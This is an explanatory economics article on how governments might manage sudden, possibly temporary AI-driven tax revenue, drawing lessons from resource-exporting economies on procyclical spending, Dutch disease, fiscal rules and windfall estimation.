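# Managing sudden public revenue from AI: what governments can learn from resource-rich economies

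## What sudden revenue did to resource exporters

A jump in the world price of oil, gas or minerals can greatly increase an exporting country's public revenue within a year, and a fall can reverse the gain just as fast. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what governments do with such income, because the results have often been poor. Nigeria, Venezuela and Mexico all had large oil windfalls and disappointing growth afterwards. The *resource curse* is the disputed finding that countries rich in oil or minerals often grow more slowly, or have worse governments, than countries without them. Finance ministries have a new reason to study this record, because some governments now collect large, unplanned revenue from artificial intelligence (AI) and cannot tell how much of it will last.

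### Rent, funds and rules

Most of this revenue is *rent*, meaning income above what it takes to keep a resource, firm or asset in its present use. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $25 to produce, including the return that investors require to keep the field running. The rent is $45, and if the state taxes it at 60 percent, the treasury gets $27 a barrel. If the price falls to $40 and the cost stays the same, the rent drops to $15 and the state's share to $9. A 43 percent fall in the price has cut public revenue by two-thirds. Public revenue that depends on rent is therefore more volatile than the price of the resource.

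Governments try to smooth that income with funds and rules. A *stabilization fund* is a public reserve that the government fills in good years and draws on when revenue falls. A *savings fund* invests temporary revenue so that some income continues after the resource runs out. *Sovereign wealth fund* is a general term for a state-owned investment fund, which may do either job or both. The two jobs conflict because governments need easy access to money for the next slump but strict limits on withdrawing money meant for the next generation. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) still recommends that commodity exporters adopt clearer savings and stabilization mandates and stronger safeguards against excessive withdrawals.

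A *fiscal rule* is a standing numerical limit on spending, deficits or debt. A spending rule caps the budget or its yearly growth. A balance rule limits the gap between spending and revenue, and an exporter may calculate that gap using its commodity's long-run price instead of today's. A debt rule caps what the state owes. Norway and Chile have the best-known rules for resource income.

### Price swings in the budget

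The simplest way a boom does harm is through ordinary budgeting. When the resource's price rises, revenue rises too, and ministers hire staff, raise subsidies and start building. When the price falls, the salaries and half-finished projects remain, lenders become wary just as the government needs to borrow, and it has to cut spending. Public spending that rises in booms and falls in slumps is called *procyclical spending*, and it makes both larger.

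According to the World Bank's *Fiscal Policy in Commodity Exporters* (2024), fiscal policy in developing economies that export commodities has been about 30 percent more procyclical and 40 percent more volatile than in other developing economies. In *Fiscal Procyclicality in Commodity Exporting Countries*, Arroyo Marioli and Vegh (2023) estimate that when commodity prices fall and output drops, procyclical government spending deepens the initial drop by 21 percent on average, which is about a sixth of the total decline. They estimate a much smaller effect on welfare, with the loss from procyclical policy equal to 2.6 percent of the loss from the ordinary business cycle in these countries.

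Volatile growth may do more harm in the long run. *Volatility and the Natural Resource Curse* (Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke, 2008) compared how much countries' yearly growth varied from 1970 to 2003. The standard deviation, which measures how far growth typically strays from its average, was 7.37 percentage points in countries where resource exports exceeded 19 percent of GDP and 2.83 percentage points where they were less than 5 percent.

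Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke argue that volatile growth can also be slow growth because firms run short of cash. A firm can pay for innovation only if it has enough money, or a patient enough bank, to survive a bad year. When resource income is volatile rather than steady, more firms run short at some point and drop the investment, even if average income is the same. The effect should be worst where banks are weak, as they are in many resource-rich countries. Governments add to the volatility by starting programmes in the boom that they must abandon later. But uncertainty can also push people to save more, which finances more investment, so the net effect has to be estimated from data rather than derived from theory.

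### Dutch disease

A resource boom can also damage a country's other export industries by raising wages, prices and the exchange rate. Economists call this *Dutch disease*, a term *The Economist* coined in 1977 for the decline of Dutch manufacturing after the gas discoveries of the 1960s (Mien and Goujon, 2021, *40 Years of Dutch Disease Literature*).

Corden and Neary's *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (1982) is the standard account. It models an economy with three sectors, labelled energy, manufactures and services. World markets set the prices of energy and manufactures. Services are whatever a country cannot trade, such as haircuts, and their price depends on supply and demand at home. The *real exchange rate* is the price of services relative to the price of traded goods. In the basic version, workers can move between sectors but capital cannot. An energy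 boom then has two effects.

The *spending effect* begins when households and the government spend some of the new income on manufactures and some on services. Imports can meet the extra demand for manufactures at the world price, but local firms must supply services such as haircuts, so the price of services rises. Service firms hire more people and bid up wages. A factory that exports must pay the higher wage while selling at the same world price, so it cuts production.

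The *resource movement effect* starts when energy firms, now more profitable, draw workers out of factories and services. Corden and Neary call the factories' loss of workers direct de-industrialisation. Services also become scarcer as service firms lose workers, so their price rises again, and higher wages squeeze factories further, as before.

Both effects shrink manufacturing. Services may grow or shrink, depending on which effect is stronger, and the real wage may rise or fall. When the booming sector employs few people, the resource movement effect is negligible and almost all of the impact comes through spending. Corden and Neary interpret Britain's experience with North Sea oil this way. A finance ministry then has some control, because it decides how much of the government's share of the revenue enters the economy and when. Mien and Goujon likewise report a model by Bruno and Sachs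 in which budget policy and households' willingness to save largely determine how much manufacturing shrinks.

The mechanism does not require resource extraction. Corden and Neary model the boom as a one-off improvement in technology, and say their analysis applies equally where technologically advanced activities displaced older industry, as in Ireland, Japan and Switzerland.

The word "disease" may not fit this result. Corden and Neary assume full employment and well-functioning markets, in which case the boom makes the country as a whole richer and only changes what people do for a living. Their result also depends on capital being unable to move between sectors. If it can move, manufacturing need not shrink. For the boom to do lasting harm, the industries that decline must be special in some way. The usual candidate is learning by doing, where factories become more productive through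 experience and the skills spread to other firms. Sachs and Warner (1997), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, compare two identical economies, one of which has a temporary boom. Its income rises immediately, but if the boom slows its growth for long enough, the other economy overtakes it, and the gap can remain even after growth returns to normal.

The evidence for that last step is thin. Sachs and Warner themselves call the case for manufacturing's special role "somewhat speculative". Mien and Goujon surveyed tests in developing countries and describe the results as inconclusive, partly because the data series are short and conditions differ widely between countries. They still consider the threat real for workers in the shrinking sectors, who may not find other jobs as easily as workers in the model do.

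### Spending before the money arrives

Economic growth can fall short of forecasts after an oil or gas discovery, even before production starts. *Evidence for a Presource Curse?* (Cust and Mihalyi, 2017) examines giant oil and gas discoveries between 1988 and 2010, each of at least 500 million barrels. Production typically starts more than five years after such a discovery. The paper compares growth in the years after each discovery with forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had published. Growth fell short by 0.83 percentage points a year on average, and by 1.77 points after the largest discoveries. The shortfall was 1.35 points in countries with weak checks on the executive, while the paper found none in countries with strong political institutions.

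Growth seems to have fallen short of forecasts both because countries did badly and because forecasters were too optimistic. In the weaker countries, growth also fell below its pre-discovery average, which optimistic forecasts cannot explain. Cust and Mihalyi estimate that institutional investors rate a country's credit more highly when its growth forecast rises, so an optimistic forecast can itself make it easier to borrow too much.

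Their main estimates measure growth, not borrowing, so the argument that debt did the damage relies on evidence from particular countries. *The Presource Curse* (2017), their article for the IMF's magazine, discusses Ghana at most length. Ghana found oil offshore in 2007 and again in 2010, and its president announced that "we are going to fly". The government followed its saving rule and put aside $484 million of oil revenue, but it also borrowed more than nine times as much, $4.5 billion, on international markets. The oil price crashed in 2014, growth dropped below 4 percent, and from 2015 the country was in an IMF programme. The crash would have hurt Ghana even if the government had been prudent, but the saving rule gave very little protection because it applied only to the fund and not to the rest of the government's balance sheet.

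Tanzania found large gas deposits offshore in 2010, kept its debt low and legislated a fiscal rule. Growth rose from 6 to 7 percent. When Cust and Mihalyi wrote, the expected investment in gas had still not come, and low prices had put production in doubt for many years, but Tanzania had not already spent the proceeds. Such delays are normal. Cust and Mihalyi cite an Ernst & Young survey that found 73 percent of oil and gas projects behind schedule.

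Expectations are hard to manage partly because the headline numbers are so large. Cust and Mihalyi cite the economist Paul Collier's calculation for a find of 500 million barrels of oil in Ghana. Spread over 20 years of production, the government's revenue might come to $30 per person a year.

### Is there a curse?

All of this shows how a windfall can go wrong, but economists have argued for three decades about whether resource-rich countries do worse as a group.

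The modern dispute began with Sachs and Warner (1995); the findings here are from the enlarged 1997 version. They compared each country's exports of farm products, minerals and fuels in 1970, as a share of GDP, with its growth over the next 20 years. An increase of 16 percentage points in that share, or one standard deviation, was associated with annual growth 1.51 percentage points lower in their simplest estimate and 0.62 points lower in their most cautious one. Over 20 years, that compounds to an income lower by about a quarter in the first case and about an eighth in the second.

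The pattern held when Sachs and Warner allowed for openness to trade, investment, the rule of law and changes in export prices. It appeared in both the 1970s, when commodity prices were high, and the 1980s. Dropping the 11 oil exporters from a sample of 71 countries barely changed it, so oil exporters alone did not account for it. Resource-heavy economies also had slower growth in manufactured exports, which fits Dutch disease, the explanation Sachs and Warner favoured.

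An average can hide a split, though. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, pointed out that Botswana, Norway, Canada and Australia were rich in resources and had done very well. They reused Sachs and Warner's data for 87 countries and let the effect of resources depend on the quality of institutions, which they scored from 0 to 1 using ratings of corruption, bureaucracy, the rule of law and the risk that the state will seize property or break contracts. Their reasoning was that rent draws talented people into competing for it where institutions reward that, and into productive business where they do not. They estimated:

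effect of resources on yearly growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

For a country that scores 0.5, the effect is −6.64, so resource exports larger by 10 percent of national income are associated with annual growth about 0.66 percentage points lower. The effect is zero at a score of 0.93, which 15 of the 87 countries reached.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the cut-off. When Mehlum and colleagues counted only minerals, institutions mattered even more, as their theory predicts for resources that are easy to loot. The same calculation then gives a break-even score of about 0.60. When they left out Africa, the institutional effect shrank and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Growth may also improve institutions, as well as the other way round. They cite follow-up work that addresses this statistically and mostly supports their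 findings, though some estimates lose significance in the smallest sample.

Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke also challenged the original finding. They re-ran the Sachs and Warner comparison with data up to 2003 and at first found the same curse. A country with resource exports worth 40 percent of GDP grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than a country with none. When they added the volatility of growth to the equation, the effect of resources disappeared. They call the traditional curse "a red herring", which is a little strong because resource dependence is itself one cause of volatile growth. In their main estimate, resources help growth directly but hurt it through volatility, and the net effect turns negative once the standard deviation of unexpected growth exceeds roughly 6.4 percentage points. The direct benefit is only weakly significant, and in some of their other estimates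 the direct effect is negative. Their companion paper, *The Volatility Curse* (2009), uses a different measure and similarly finds that a high level of rent seems to raise growth, while swings in rent lower it.

Earlier studies generally measured resource exports as a share of GDP, which captures *dependence*. A country can score high because it has a lot of oil or because the rest of its economy is small. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke cite several studies in which *abundance*, the value of the resources in the ground, is associated with faster growth. The abundance figures are also imperfect, since they rest on assumptions about future prices and on a single year's valuation. Still, a resource curse that disappears when researchers measure the resources themselves is a weak argument for leaving them in the ground.

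The political effects of resource wealth are no more settled. Many scholars had compared countries and found that those with oil were less democratic. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), objected that such comparisons cannot separate the effect of oil from other differences between countries, including their history before oil. They instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil or minerals. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the field after that challenge and still judged the evidence robust that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, is associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in poorer countries. Haber and Menaldo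 tested democracy, not growth, so their result does not refute Sachs and Warner. But their objection to comparing countries also applies to Sachs and Warner's work, because something unmeasured could make a country both grow slowly and depend on raw materials.

Resource wealth alone does little to determine how exporters fare. Outcomes vary with the quality of institutions and with how much volatility reaches the economy. A government has some influence over both, though it can change the second more quickly. Nobody has established how good institutions must be, or how much volatility an economy can safely absorb.

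Resource exporters fared very differently, as Botswana and Zambia show. Both are landlocked countries in southern Africa that came to depend on one mineral. Diamonds supplied about 40 percent of Botswana's GDP, and in 2006 Mehlum and colleagues credited the country with the world's fastest growth since 1965 and the best corruption score in Africa. Zambia depended on copper, and when the price dropped suddenly, it left a gap in the country's external accounts that closed only when copper recovered in the mid-2000s, according to Mien and Goujon. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke cite Zambia as a country so volatile that resource dependence held back its growth. Comparing the two countries cannot show whether institutions or the price crash mattered more, because Zambia had both weaker institutions and the price crash.

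## Where AI revenue comes from and how it differs from oil revenue

An *AI windfall* is public revenue that rises suddenly because of AI and may not last. Governments collect it mostly through taxes that predate the boom, on company profits, investors' gains, employees' pay and electricity. A copper exporter such as Zambia can follow its public revenue by watching the copper price. AI has no equivalent price, and tax returns do not show how much of anyone's income came from AI, so officials have to infer the size of a windfall from the companies and markets behind it.

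### Profits, shares and pay

When a cloud company buys AI chips, the chip maker earns a profit, and the country that taxes the chip maker collects part of it, as South Korea does from its memory-chip makers. If investors expect the profits to continue, the chip maker's share price also rises. Governments then collect tax from shareholders who sell at a gain and from employees paid in shares.

Suppose a company promises an engineer 1,000 shares that become hers after a year. If the price rises from $100 to $200 in that time, her taxable pay is $200,000 instead of $100,000. Employers typically sell some of the shares immediately to pay the tax, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature on the budget. If she later sells the rest at $250, she also owes tax on a capital gain of $50 a share.

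California taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, so its budget depends heavily on both. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that ten large technology companies withhold about $14 billion a year in tax from stock pay. This accounts for 13 percent of the state's income tax withholding and nearly 40 percent of its growth so far in 2026. The estimate excludes the AI developer Anthropic, which only recently became a public company.

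Income tax collections in California grew at twice their historical norm over the last three fiscal years, according to *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), from the Legislative Analyst's Office. Some of that money is *above-trend revenue*, meaning tax receipts above their long-run growth path. Much of it has also been *above-forecast revenue*, meaning receipts above the official budget forecast for the year. A government that forecasts too cautiously can beat its forecast in a normal year, so only the comparison with the trend gives a hint of how much revenue might disappear.

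California is gaining mainly from taxes on people who own or receive shares, and much less from taxes on companies. *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026) reports that the state senate's Republican fiscal office attributed a $53 billion rise in projected tax revenue since the 2025 budget to AI-driven capital gains. The rise covers a three-year budget window, so it averages about $18 billion a year. For scale, *The 2026-27 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) put income tax at $152.4 billion in 2025-26, up $21.1 billion in a year, while corporation tax rose by only $3.5 billion.

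California officials attribute the gain to AI more firmly than those of any other state. Early in 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office called its improved revenue outlook "entirely attributable" to income tax, driven by enthusiasm about AI and the related stock market boom. By that account, the gain depends on what investors expect of AI, and their expectations can change before any AI company's sales do. The office now projects a $2 billion deficit for 2027-28 even without a crash, because the state has committed to spending more than it collects. If share prices peak at the end of 2026 and crash during 2027, the office expects annual deficits above $30 billion. *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) puts the figure at $35 billion by 2028-29.

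Minnesota expects to end its 2028-29 budget period with $5.7 billion in hand, up from the $377 million forecast in February. The state's forecasters, quoted in the Minnesota House of Representatives' *SESSION DAILY* (2026), attribute the revenue gains to "volatile sources: corporate profits and capital gains". They credit AI-related business investment with most of the improvement in the economic outlook, and add that growth in wages and employment remains low. About $5 billion of the $5.7 billion is left over from the current two-year budget rather than added by the next one. The forecasters expect a gap of $1.8 billion by 2030-31, as spending grows faster than revenue.

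Busy financial markets can also raise revenue. South Korea and Taiwan tax each sale of shares, which brings in money even when prices are falling. New York state gains revenue from the profits and pay of Wall Street firms. In October it raised its forecast of tax revenue for the current fiscal year by $8.1 billion, largely because of income tax, Marsden reports. Wall Street's profits reached $45.9 billion in the first half of 2026, 51.3 percent more than a year before. The state comptroller listed AI spending as one cause, along with mergers and heavy trading, so an unknown part of the $8.1 billion is due to AI.

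### Taxing the data centres

Virginia taxes data centre operators rather than shareholders. Since July 2026, operators have owed the state 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year would owe about $96 million. The state's general budget can keep up to $600 million a year, and anything above that goes into a fund that pays refunds to operators. Just over six such sites would reach the cap, though actual collections may fall short of it. The tax applies to data centres of every kind, so its proceeds do not measure AI revenue.

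Revenue from such a tax depends on electricity use, so it continues when share prices fall, as long as the servers run, and does not rise just because profits do. North Carolina repealed its sales tax exemption for data centres' electricity in 2026 and expects $21.4 million from the change in fiscal 2027. Minnesota ended a similar exemption in July 2025. These taxes look steadier than California's windfall, but they raise much less.

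### Rising profits and falling tax

An AI boom can reduce tax revenue from companies, as it has for the US federal government. American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year (Hindustan Times, *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*, 2026). Over roughly the same period, corporate tax payments fell by $96 billion, or 25 percent, after falling 15 percent the year before (Faler, *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, 2026).

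A large part of the explanation is *expensing*, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment from its taxable profit in the first year. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on servers. If it deducted $2 billion a year for five years, it would save $420 million in tax each year at the 21 percent federal rate. With expensing, it saves $2.1 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards. The total saving is the same, but the treasury collects the tax later. As long as the company invests more each year than the year before, its new deductions keep its tax bill low. Part of the missing revenue is therefore delayed, and should arrive once investment levels off, provided that the data centres turn out to be profitable.

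In 2025, as spending on AI was accelerating, Congress passed the current tax rules, which apply to business investment in general. Microsoft's current tax bill fell from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in a year while its income rose sharply. The Treasury also loosened a minimum tax on large companies, a change that Meta said had saved it billions. Goldman Sachs expects AI spending in the United States to approach $600 billion in 2026. The effect on US tax revenue depends partly on where the equipment comes from. If an American company buys from an American chip maker, the seller's taxable profit offsets part of the buyer's deduction, but if it buys from a Korean chip maker, the United States gives the deduction and South Korea taxes the profit.

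It is unclear how much of the $96 billion is due to AI. Faler points out that companies pay in quarterly instalments without explaining them, so forecasters must wait for annual returns. Many companies had also just finished paying a one-off charge on overseas profits, which makes the new total look low compared with earlier totals that included it. Tariff refunds make the total harder still to interpret. The federal government also taxes capital gains and stock pay, so a fall in corporate tax doesn't show the whole change in its revenue.

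Critics of expensing say it pays companies for what they would have done anyway. Matt Gardner of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a liberal research group, argues that companies are racing to build AI because they expect it to be very profitable. That seems a strong objection to a federal tax break. A state has a better reason to offer one, because a company determined to build somewhere may still choose its site based on taxes.

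States that compete for data centres can still lose a lot of revenue. Wisconsin may forgo $1.5 billion in sales tax between 2024 and 2028 through exemptions for data centres, according to a state estimate that Marsden cites. A $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle is under construction there. It could eventually pay substantial property tax, but much of the early increase will go towards repaying infrastructure costs. Maine and Nebraska have repealed their incentives, New Jersey has halved a planned $500 million programme, and Arizona, Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio have moved to pause or restrict new tax breaks.

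Most countries tax neither the leading AI developers nor the companies that make their chips. When a British law firm pays for an American AI service, the fee counts as a cost in Britain, and the profit on it arises mainly abroad. The British government collects more tax if the law firm becomes more profitable, but loses income tax and national insurance if the firm employs fewer clerks. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* argues that most countries should worry about falling revenue, because profits may concentrate in a few multinationals that can move them across borders.

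*Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports that the credit-rating firm Moody's warned against treating AI as an "immediate fiscal windfall". Its analysts expect governments to pay for power grids, retraining and income support before much extra revenue arrives. They also think countries without an AI industry can gain from better tax administration, which could raise up to 1.3 percent of GDP where enforcement is weak.

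### What AI does to taxes on work

Taxes on labour supply two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to Wenger's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026). AI could move income from wages, which are heavily taxed, to profits, which are lightly taxed. The Economist's *How to share the AI windfall. Are taxes enough?* (2026) warns that the rich world's model of taxing mostly work and consumption may collapse if AI advances as fast as its promoters suggest. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) likewise think that wage taxes may lose importance first, if labour's share of income falls, and consumption taxes later, if AI systems themselves absorb a growing share of resources.

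Some of this shift may already be under way. Fortune (2026) reports that workers' share of US income has fallen to its lowest level on record while profit margins keep reaching new highs. This does not prove that AI caused the fall, and economists who study the budget have mostly had to work with scenarios.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution paper by Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), models a hopeful case in which a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity over ten years cuts the annual federal deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. It then adds five complications particular to AI that could together offset more than half of this improvement. People live longer and draw more in pensions and health care, displaced workers need income support, income shifts from labour to capital, interest rates rise, and an arms race raises defence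 spending. Only the shift from labour to capital works mainly through tax, so a government could protect its tax base completely and still lose much of the gain. The result depends most on how fast GDP grows, which is also the hardest to know.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) looks 30 years ahead and considers who would receive the extra income from AI. Official projections show federal debt rising from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent at the end of that period. The table gives the paper's estimates of how far AI would lower the 175 percent figure if Congress changed nothing.

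| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | Everyone, in proportion to existing income | 39% of GDP |
| 0.5 percentage points | The top fifth of households, from work and capital | 49% of GDP |
| 1 percentage point | The top fifth, from capital alone | 49% of GDP |
| 1 percentage point | The top fifth, from work and capital | 94% of GDP |

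Doubling the growth effect leaves debt no lower if all the extra income goes to owners of capital. The reason is the tax rate. Households in the top fifth pay an average of 25.9 percent on their income. For capital income, Dynan and colleagues start with a rate of about 10 percent on new investments that earn just enough to justify their cost. For existing assets, and for profits above that level, they combine the 21 percent corporate rate with an effective 9 percent on capital gains:

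1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 28 percent

Averaging the 10 and 28 percent rates gives 19 percent, lowered to 15 percent to allow for evasion. Profits above the ordinary return are rent, so in this calculation AI rent is taxed about as heavily as a rich household's other income. The revenue loss comes from ordinary returns on new equipment, which expensing leaves almost untaxed. If AI companies earn large rents, 15 percent may be too low.

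Those rates can also be used to estimate roughly when AI would reduce tax revenue. Moving income worth 10 percent of GDP from the 25.9 percent rate to the 15 percent rate loses revenue worth about 1.1 percent of GDP. If all new income goes to capital, the economy has to grow by about an additional 7 percent to replace that revenue. Even then, revenue would be a smaller share of GDP than before. The loss would be smaller if AI mainly displaced low-paid workers, whose income tax rate, as Dynan and colleagues note, may be close to the rate on capital or below it.

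In the scenario where everyone gains proportionally, growth reduces debt mainly because public spending grows more slowly than GDP. This accounts for 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction, while higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let spending fall relative to GDP, since most categories of federal spending outside pensions and health care have shown no trend relative to GDP for decades. If Congress let spending keep pace with GDP, most of the debt reduction would disappear.

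The Budget Lab at Yale reaches a similar conclusion with its own model. An AI productivity boom would do little for the federal budget under current tax policy, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). If AI replaces workers and shifts income towards capital, the extra revenue could be roughly half as large by 2030, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*

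In all of these models, AI helps the federal budget if it raises growth substantially. The pessimistic view, which Moody's shares, is that lost taxes on labour could exceed the gains elsewhere. That is most plausible where AI replaces workers without adding much to output, or where the profits go to companies in another country. A government can receive a windfall today and still face a weaker tax base in ten years.

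### AI revenue and oil revenue compared

**Exhaustibility.** Oil is finite, and geologists can estimate how much an exporter has left. Economists therefore advise exporters to work out how much income the remaining oil can support and to save the rest. Governments cannot make that calculation for AI revenue because there is no stock to measure. AI profits could grow for decades, or vanish if a competitor offers the same service for less. Governments still have reason to save, because they do not know how long the revenue will last.

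An oil field stays where it is, so a government can tax its rent heavily without driving it away. This is less true of AI, because companies can shift profits between countries, highly paid employees can move, and developers can compare tax bills before choosing where to build. A finished data centre is closer to an oil field, since the owner cannot move it and must keep buying new servers for it. Washington state has ended its sales tax exemption for replacement server equipment, which raises the tax on these existing sites. But taxing them too heavily may discourage developers from building new ones in the state.

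**Concentration.** The usual advice to exporters not to rely on one product applies even more strongly to AI. The Legislative Analyst's Office values California's five largest technology companies at $15 trillion, and the state's technology companies make up more than 60 percent of the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large listed companies. Oil of similar quality sells at much the same price whichever country it comes from, but AI companies compete to replace one another's products. California could therefore lose revenue while AI as a whole prospers, if the most successful companies are elsewhere.

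**Price risk.** Oil revenue depends on the level of the oil price, while capital gains tax depends on how much a share's price has risen since its owner bought it. If oil stays at $70 for a second year, the treasury in the earlier example gets its $27 a barrel again. If an investor buys a share at $100 and sells it at $200, the government taxes a gain of $100. If the price then stays at $200, the next owner has no gain to tax. Capital gains revenue can therefore fall without a crash, once share prices have stopped rising for long enough that investors run out of old gains to sell. Tax on stock pay behaves more like oil revenue, because the value of the pay follows the level of the share price.

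A crash in share prices can reduce public revenue for years. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, California's revenue fell by 18 percent in 2001-02, 17 percent in 2008-09 and 21 percent in 2022-23, each time soon after a boom had led officials to raise their forecasts. The office (2026) also found that income tax alone has dropped by 30 percent for three years after major downturns. The case for caution is therefore at least as strong as for oil. However, the usual method of budgeting on a long-run price works less well, because nobody has a reliable long-run price for AI shares. The office instead recommends a forecast somewhat below what recent collections suggest, and separately tests the budget against a crash.

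In most oil-exporting countries, the state owns the oil underground, so it can charge for extraction on top of any tax or leave the oil in the ground. Private companies own the chips, models and data centres behind AI, so governments can claim only what tax law gives them, and advice about licensing, royalties and the pace of extraction mostly doesn't apply. Proposed public shareholdings in AI companies would bring governments closer to an oil state's position.

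AI revenue can arrive faster than oil revenue. Oil typically takes more than five years to flow after a large discovery, and Ghana borrowed heavily in the meantime. Minnesota's budget outlook, by contrast, changed by more than $5 billion in nine months. Ghana's warning about borrowing against future revenue applies less to states that already have the cash, but they have to decide what to do with it before they have any rules for it. The warning matters more for national governments that count on AI to pay off their debts. Fortune reports that the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve both expect an AI productivity boom large enough to ease worries about a $40 trillion debt. Even if the revenue came, it might not help, because politicians might spend more, according to a column on interest.co.nz.

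An oil boom tends to raise domestic wages and spending, so income and sales tax revenue often rises too. The danger is that the government neglects those taxes because it no longer needs them. AI could reduce revenue from taxes on work even if the government maintains them, which makes the usual advice to keep a broad tax base more important and harder to follow. The loss is easy to miss because it comes after the gain. Share prices reflect profits that investors expect years from now, so a government can collect capital gains tax on those profits before companies earn them. If companies will earn some of those profits by employing fewer people, the government gains revenue now but loses income and payroll tax every year afterwards. A finance ministry should subtract that expected loss before counting the money as a windfall.

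## Deciding how much to spend each year

Before a finance ministry decides how much to spend, it needs to estimate how much of this year's revenue will last. This is difficult because a tax receipt looks the same whether it comes from a lasting rise in profits or from one good year.

### Separating temporary from lasting revenue

The simplest method is to average the last ten years of revenue, adjusted for inflation, and treat anything above the average as temporary. South Korea's Future Fund uses a formula with a ten-year trend. Suppose revenue has been 100 a year for a long time and then jumps to 120. In the fifth year at the new level, the ten-year average reaches 110. The ministry would then count half of the extra 20 as lasting, regardless of how long the boom will continue. If the boom is about to end, the government will be left with a budget of 110 and revenue of only 100, and if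 it continues for decades, the government will have saved more than it needed to.

Chile uses outside experts' estimates to decide how much to spend each year, as Frankel explains in *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality* (2011). Each year, a panel of people from mining companies, finance, research centres and universities estimates the average price of copper over the next ten years. A second panel estimates how far the economy is above or below its trend. The finance ministry then calculates what its revenue would be at that copper price if the economy were on trend, and bases the budget on that amount. By 2008, copper cost more than four times what it had in 2001, and the government was under strong pressure to treat the increase as permanent. The copper panel judged most of the increase temporary, and the price fell part of the way back the following year.

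The panel could not have learned this from recent prices alone. Frankel tested whether copper tends to return to its long-run price and found no clear sign of it in 30 years of data. With data going back to 1784, he estimated that about 13 percent of the gap closes each year. He also calculated how long a record such a test needs. If a tenth of the gap closes each year, nine-tenths of it remains a year later, and the number of years required for a confident result is:

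N > [3 ÷ (1 − 0.9)]² × (1 − 0.9²) = 900 × 0.19 = 171

A boom can look permanent to anyone who has only a few decades of price data. Options prices also showed that traders were less certain about copper's future price when the current price was far above the long-run average, which is when a ministry most needs a good estimate.

A panel for AI revenue would have no long record or single price to use, but it could estimate the normal level of capital gains and chip makers' profits relative to national income. That is easier for a place like California, which taxed capital gains through several booms and crashes before AI, than for a government with a new source of revenue.

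Ireland's Department of Finance estimates how much corporation tax exceeds what the growth of domestic businesses would explain, and attributes the excess to the exceptional performance of foreign multinationals. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the country's budget watchdog, uses these estimates, according to its *Supporting items Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026). The council's *Pre-Budget 2027 Statement* (2026) says that Eli Lilly, Microsoft and Apple probably paid almost half of all Irish corporation tax in 2025. Eli Lilly makes medicines, so much of Ireland's windfall has nothing to do with AI. But Ireland has the same problem as a government with an AI windfall, because its revenue depends on a few foreign companies and nobody knows how long their profits will last.

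The council's *Pre-Budget 2026 Statement* (2025) and *Fiscal Assessment Report November 2025* (2025) contain earlier estimates for 2026, which changed a great deal within a year.

| Date of estimate | Windfall corporation tax in 2026 | Budget surplus in 2026 | Balance without the windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | €13.1 billion | €2.1 billion | −€11.0 billion |
| November 2025 | €18.7 billion | €5.1 billion | −€13.6 billion |
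| August 2026 | €20.0 billion | €9.0 billion | −€11.0 billion |

The estimated windfall grew by more than half, but the deficit without it was the same at the end as at the start. When corporation tax comes in higher than expected and the department classes the extra as windfall, the surplus and the windfall rise by the same amount, so the deficit without the windfall doesn't change. A ministry can therefore be quite unsure how large a windfall is and still know roughly how far its spending exceeds its lasting revenue. That deficit is probably the more useful number for setting a budget, though it still depends on the department being right about which tax will last.

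### Optimism in official forecasts

Governments tend to overestimate future revenue, especially in booms. Frankel compared official budget forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, the budget balance turned out worse than forecast by 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. Three-year forecasts of economic growth were also too high, by 1.8 percentage points. For each additional percent that GDP was above its trend, the three-year budget forecast was too optimistic by about another 0.3 percent of GDP. Forecasters assumed that booms would continue, but they were also too optimistic in slumps because they expected the economy to recover.

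In 2001, for example, the White House forecast US budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years. The forecast helped persuade Congress to cut taxes and raise spending, but the ten-year outlook soon became a deficit of about the same size.

A fiscal rule can make forecasts even more optimistic. Frankel found a larger optimistic bias in eurozone countries, which had promised to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. A finance minister who must show that next year's budget meets a limit will find it much less painful to assume more growth than to cut spending.

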